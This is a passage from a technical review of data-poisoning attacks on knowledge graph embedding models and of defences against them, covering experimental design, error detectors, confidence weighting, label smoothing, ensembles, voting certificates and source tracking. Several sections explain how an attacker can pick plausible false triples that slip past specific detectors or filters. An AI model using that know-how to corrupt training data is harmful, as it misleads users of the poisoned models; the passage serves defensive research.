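| Ranked in the top ten | 10 | 7 | 2 |

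A target that starts at rank 5 can rise as well as fall, so random changes in rank partly cancel out. The two experiments also trained their models with different loss functions, which may account for some of the difference. In one of their tests, Pezeshkpour and colleagues attacked every test triple rather than a selected subset. Random additions lowered DistMult's MRR on YAGO3-10 by only 0.016 in that test, compared with 0.09 when the targets were the 100 least certain triples.

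Li and colleagues tried to reduce randomness by accepting only targets that all four of their models ranked first. This should exclude many triples that ranked first by luck, yet random deletions on FB15k-237 still left DistMult with an MRR of 0.66, the same as in 2021. This is further evidence that the old filter, which they probably used, mattered more than the selection of targets. Their results also show that small differences in MRR mean little on this graph. When they limited the language model to a shortlist of five triples, its deletions left DistMult at 0.70, higher than after random deletions.

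A better test would be to retrain the model several times on the unchanged graph and choose targets that rank first in most runs. Hits@10 would also be steadier than Hits@1, because the runs in *Link Prediction or Perdition* mostly agreed on whether the correct answer was in the top ten.

### Many targets at once

Nearly all these experiments apply the edits for all targets to one graph and retrain the model once. "One edit per target" is therefore an average, and edits meant for one target may also affect others.

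With 100 targets and one edit each, such overlaps should be uncommon, except around hubs. They are much harder to avoid in the test of inference patterns, which attacked 5,359 targets at once for TransE on FB15k-237. Each target links two entities, so the targets fill 10,718 entity positions in a graph with about 14,500 entities. If one country is the object of 50 targets, the symmetry attack can add up to 50 triples around that country, although the nominal budget is two per target. Bhardwaj and colleagues also removed duplicate edits before retraining, so some targets may have shared an edit, and the average number of edits per target may be below two.

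Random edits in the neighbourhood control for some of this because they cluster around the same entities as the attack's edits. For TransE on WN18RR, random additions across the whole graph lowered the targets' MRR only from 0.36 to 0.35, while random additions around the targets lowered it to 0.28. If an attack were compared only with random edits across the whole graph, that difference would be attributed to its choice of edits, even if it chose no better than chance within the neighbourhood.

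The overlap can bias the results in either direction, because two edits around a shared entity may reinforce each other or cancel out. To measure a true per-target budget, the experimenters would have to attack one target, retrain, and return to the clean graph before attacking the next, as Yang and colleagues did with their planted abstracts. At the earlier estimate of 75 minutes per training run, 100 targets would take about five days for each attack and model, and a budget curve with five points would take almost four weeks.

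## Detecting poisoned triples and training more robust models

A defender usually sees only the edited graph and doesn't know which predictions the attacker wanted to change. Most methods that could help were designed for accidental errors. Sharma, Kouagou and Ngonga (2025), in *Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, searched the literature up to September 2024 and found only one defence against deliberately chosen edits. Success against random errors is weak evidence of protection from an attacker, who can choose edits that a known defence would miss.

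### Flagging the triple with the least influence

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also used CRIAGE to find errors. They reasoned that a false triple is inconsistent with its neighbours, so the model should rely little on it when predicting them. To check the neighbourhood of a training triple (s, r, o), the detector estimates how much removing each other triple ending in o would change the score of (s, r, o). It flags the triple whose removal would change the score least.

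To test this, they picked 100 training triples, planted one false triple next to each, and retrained DistMult. The table shows the percentage of planted triples that each method found. The first figure in each pair is the rate when the method may name one suspect, and the second is the rate when it may name two.

| Suspect chosen by | Random subject and relation | Random subject only |
|---|---|---|
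| Random choice | 19.7 / 39.4 | 19.7 / 39.4 |
| Lowest score | 16 / 37 | 26 / 47 |
| CRIAGE | 42 / 62 | 55 / 76 |

Picking the lowest-scoring neighbour was hardly better than chance, probably because the model had trained on the planted triples and raised their scores.

Detection was easier in the test because each neighbourhood contained exactly one error. On a real graph, the same procedure would also flag a genuine triple in every neighbourhood without an error. If 2% of neighbourhoods contained a planted triple and the detector found 55% of them, about one flag in 90 would be correct.

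The planted triples were also random, whereas an attacker using CRIAGE picks the addition with the most influence. Suppose a neighbourhood has two genuine triples that raise the checked score by 0.30 and 0.02, and a planted triple that lowers it by 0.44. The detector would flag the genuine triple that adds 0.02, which has the least effect because other evidence makes it redundant.

The change in the paper's formula can be negative, so the formula can also be read as taking the lowest signed value. The three values would then be 0.30, 0.02 and −0.44, and the detector would flag the planted triple. This version might catch some degradation attacks, but it would miss a planted triple that raises its neighbours' scores. Pezeshkpour and colleagues did not test the detector on the triples their own attack adds. The detector also can't flag a deletion, because the deleted triple is no longer there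 to check.

### Checking a triple against its surroundings

Later detectors use more of the graph around a triple to find errors, which can be common. *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2025) reports that about 26% of the triples in NELL, an automatically built graph, are wrong (roughly 600,000 triples). One detector in the survey, HEAR, evaluates a triple using the other paths between its two entities. Another, CAGED, treats each triple as a node in a new graph and combines embedding training with contrastive learning, which trains a model to recognise different views of the same thing. CAGED also limits the influence of suspicious triples on their neighbours' vectors during training, according to *Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs* (2025). *Harnessing Diverse Perspectives* (2025) proposes a team of agents that detect errors using the triples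 that start or end at either entity as context.

These methods look for triples that do not fit the surrounding graph, but a well-chosen false triple may fit better than a true one. In the eight-triple graph, an attacker can promote (Ben, lives in, Oslo) by adding (Ben, works for, Borealis). A path already supports this false triple, because Ben is a friend of Carla and Carla works for Borealis. The genuine triple (Ben, works for, Acme) has no such support, since no other path connects Ben to Acme. A detector that relied only on paths would therefore rate the false triple as more plausible than the genuine one.

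Accidental errors also make planted triples harder to find. If someone added 100 false triples to NELL, a perfect detector would list them along with 600,000 accidental errors. Deleting everything on the list would remove the planted triples, but real detectors make mistakes, and a person checking the list would find about one planted triple in every 6,000.

### Giving doubtful triples less weight

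Instead of deleting suspicious triples, a defender can let them count for less in training. Sharma and colleagues trace this approach to CKRL, a variant of TransE that Xie, Liu and colleagues proposed in 2018. It multiplies each triple's loss by a confidence C:

C · max(0, γ + d − d′)

One part of the confidence C depends on how well the triple fits the current vectors. This part shrinks by a constant factor each time the triple fails the check and grows by a constant amount each time it passes. With an illustrative factor of 0.9 and a growth of 0.01, ten failures reduce this part from 1 to 0.35, and returning to 1 takes 65 passes. The other part of C depends on whether paths between the two entities support the relation.

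This should weaken absurd additions on dense graphs, where many genuine triples keep the planted one from fitting. On sparse graphs it could strengthen the attack. In the two-dimensional example from the section on direct attacks, three planted triples outweighed two genuine ones, so the genuine ones fit worse. Their confidence could therefore drop first, which would let the planted triples pull the entity further.

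Other versions add different evidence. TransT checks whether the two entities' types and text descriptions suit the relation, which should catch absurd additions like those CRIAGE tends to choose. PTrustE relies more on paths, and Sharma and colleagues consider it less suitable for sparse graphs. They class all these methods as protection against natural noise and say that confidence scores have trouble with adversarial noise.

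A 2023 method removes doubtful triples before training, using reinforcement learning. An agent decides which triples to keep, and its reward is the average plausibility of the kept triples plus a bonus for keeping more of them:

R = m + α · n/N

Here m is the average score of the n triples kept, N is the number in the whole graph, and α sets the size of the bonus. Keeping one more triple with score f changes the average by (f − m)/(n + 1) and the bonus by α/N. The reward therefore rises whenever

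f > m − α(n + 1)/N

If the agent keeps nearly everything, the threshold is about m − α. The reward therefore acts as a plausibility cutoff, and an attacker who can estimate the scores can choose triples above it. RATA already prefers plausible additions for a similar reason. The method takes scores from several embedding models, which makes the cutoff harder to predict. However, Sharma and colleagues warn that it may discard many triples, possibly including correct ones.

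For attacks on the whole graph, a plausibility filter looks more promising. The most harmful additions in *Mind The Margins* were usually triples that the model scored as implausible, so filtering them out should block most of the damage from additions. Memariani and colleagues did not test such a filter, and it would not prevent deletions.

### Training against generated errors

Adversarial training trains a model on examples designed to cause errors. This works for image classifiers because the defender knows the correct label of every altered image. It is harder with poisoned triples because each one is labelled "true" and the defender doesn't know that the label is wrong.

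NoiGAN generates its own errors for training. A generator network produces plausible false triples, and a discriminator network learns to distinguish them from triples in the graph. The discriminator's output then serves as the confidence weight in training. How well this works against an attacker depends on whether the generator's errors resemble the attacker's. Sharma and colleagues describe NoiGAN as a defence against noise and list unstable training as a weakness.

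The survey found only one defence against chosen edits, described in *Defense Against Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The method also trains on generated false triples, then looks for malicious additions around a target by training models on different parts of the surrounding graph and comparing their predictions. If a planted triple is in only some of the parts, the models trained on those parts may disagree with the others. The survey reports no figures on how many planted triples the method catches. A defender would also need to know which targets to check, and models often disagree even without an attack, as the retraining experiments in the previous section showed.

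### Softer labels

Ordinary training sets the target for every triple in the graph to 1, meaning certainly true. Label smoothing lowers that target to, say, 0.95 and raises the target for false triples from 0 to 0.05. *From Label Smoothing to Label Relaxation* proposes label relaxation, which replaces the single target with a range.

Memariani, Röder and colleagues (2025), in *Link Prediction Under Non-targeted Attacks*, tested whether such labels make link prediction more robust. They trained six models on five graphs with random noise levels from 0 to 64%, and compared seven soft-label methods with ordinary labels in a total of 8,760 experiments. Some methods used a fixed amount of smoothing, and others adjusted it during training, adding more when the model seemed to be growing overconfident. Soft labels brought a statistically significant improvement in 41 of 48 groups of experiments.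 (The presentation describes the groups as eight noise levels on five graphs, which would make 40. Eight noise levels and six models would make 48.)

If one successful method out of seven was enough to count a group as improved, chance alone could produce up to about 14 successes at the 0.05 threshold. The observed number was 41, so the benefit against random noise is probably real. Adjusting the smoothing during training worked better than searching for the best fixed amount, and the search took 50 training runs for each model and graph.

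The experiments did not include chosen edits, but the algebra of CRIAGE suggests how smoothing might affect them. A planted triple with probability φ pulls on the object's vector in proportion to 1 − φ. Smoothing changes this to 0.95 − φ, so for an implausible triple with φ = 0.1 the pull falls only from 0.90 to 0.85. Smoothing has a larger effect on the old triples, which each resist the pull in proportion to φ(1 − φ). If it keeps their probabilities at 0.95 rather than 0.99, this factor rises almost fivefold, from 0.0099 to 0.0475. The vector should therefore move less. But smoothing also narrows the gap in score between true and false triples, so a smaller movement may be enough to change the ranking. Finding out which effect is stronger would require attacking a model trained with smoothing.

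### Ensembles and certificates

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models. Wan, Du and colleagues (2020) train each model on a different part of the graph, collected by random walks, and give more weight to models whose predictions are less uncertain. In their tests, the ensemble did much better than single models when they added noise to the graph. Sharma and colleagues expect the ensemble to have a limited effect against an attacker. One likely reason is that random walks can overlap, so a single planted triple may enter the training data of many models.

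If the parts don't overlap, a defender can prove that adding or deleting up to k triples won't change the top answer to a given query. This proof, called a robustness certificate, covers every possible choice of edits within that limit, whereas a test covers only the attacks that were tried.

The argument goes as follows. The defender uses a fixed rule to assign each triple to one of several subsets, trains one model on each subset, and lets every model vote for its top answer. The rule must depend only on the triple itself, so that an edit doesn't move other triples between subsets. Adding or deleting one triple then affects one subset, one model and at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up and narrows the gap by two. If the winner has a votes and the runner-up has b, the answer is safe against k edits whenever

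a − b > 2k

Suppose 25 models answer (Ben, lives in, ?), with 15 votes for Lisbon, 6 for Oslo and 4 for other places. The gap is 9, so the answer is safe against four edits, which could at worst narrow the vote to 11 to 10. A fifth edit could give Oslo the lead. A replacement counts as two edits, because the old triple and the new one may belong to different subsets. Training must also be exactly repeatable, or models could change their votes even if the attacker never touched their subsets.

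Knowledge graphs are a difficult case for this method because they have few triples per entity. Splitting FB15k-237 into 25 subsets leaves each model with about 10,900 triples, or 0.75 per entity instead of 18.7. The split also separates triples that a model needs to combine. A model can infer Ben's home from his employer only if (Ben, works for, Acme) and (Acme, based in, Lisbon) are in the same subset, which has a probability of 1 in 25.

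On WN18RR, many predictions depend on a single mirror triple and change when it is deleted. No method could validly certify them against that deletion, so a defender would need a model that draws on other evidence. Certificates are also impractical against attacks on the whole graph. Withstanding changes to 2% of FB15k-237, or about 5,400 additions or deletions, would take more than 10,800 models with 25 triples each.

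The survey by Sharma and colleagues lists no certificate against edited triples. *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising* proposes certified robustness measures for embedding models, but they concern noise in the vectors. They use randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to an input many times and combines the resulting predictions. This can guarantee that a prediction stays the same as long as the vectors move less than a certain distance. To extend this guarantee to poisoning, a defender would also need a limit on how far k edits can move the vectors during retraining. The stability bound behind Gradient Rollback is a step towards such a limit, but it may be too loose to be useful.

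### Reviewing edits and tracing sources

A defender can also try to stop bad edits before the model trains on them. Memariani, Röder and colleagues point out that checking facts is resource-intensive because it requires a trusted reference and a search for evidence. On Wikidata, patrollers using the newer detector described in the first section would have to review about 250,000 edits a day to catch nearly all the vandalism, and they might still miss plausible poisoned triples.

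Restricting who can edit the most heavily used items probably protects the wrong items from poisoning. Those items tend to have many triples, which already makes them harder to poison. Obscure items with two or three triples are easier targets, and anyone can usually edit them.

An edit history is the most direct defence against deletions. The defender can compare the new graph with the version used for the last training run and review the missing triples. In a sparse graph, the defender could reasonably start with deletions that remove a large share of an entity's triples. The poisoning experiments did not test this kind of review.

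Records of where each triple came from could help protect graphs built from text. The medical graph that Scorpius poisoned did not require more than one source for a link. If it required at least two independent papers, a single fake abstract would no longer be enough to add a false link, but the graph would also lose every genuine discovery reported in only one paper.

Source records would also allow a better version of the majority vote. The defender could split the papers, rather than the triples, into subsets and build a separate graph from each. One fake abstract would then change at most one vote, even if it contained dozens of false links. Well-documented links would appear in many of the graphs, so each model would lose less evidence than when each triple goes to only one model.
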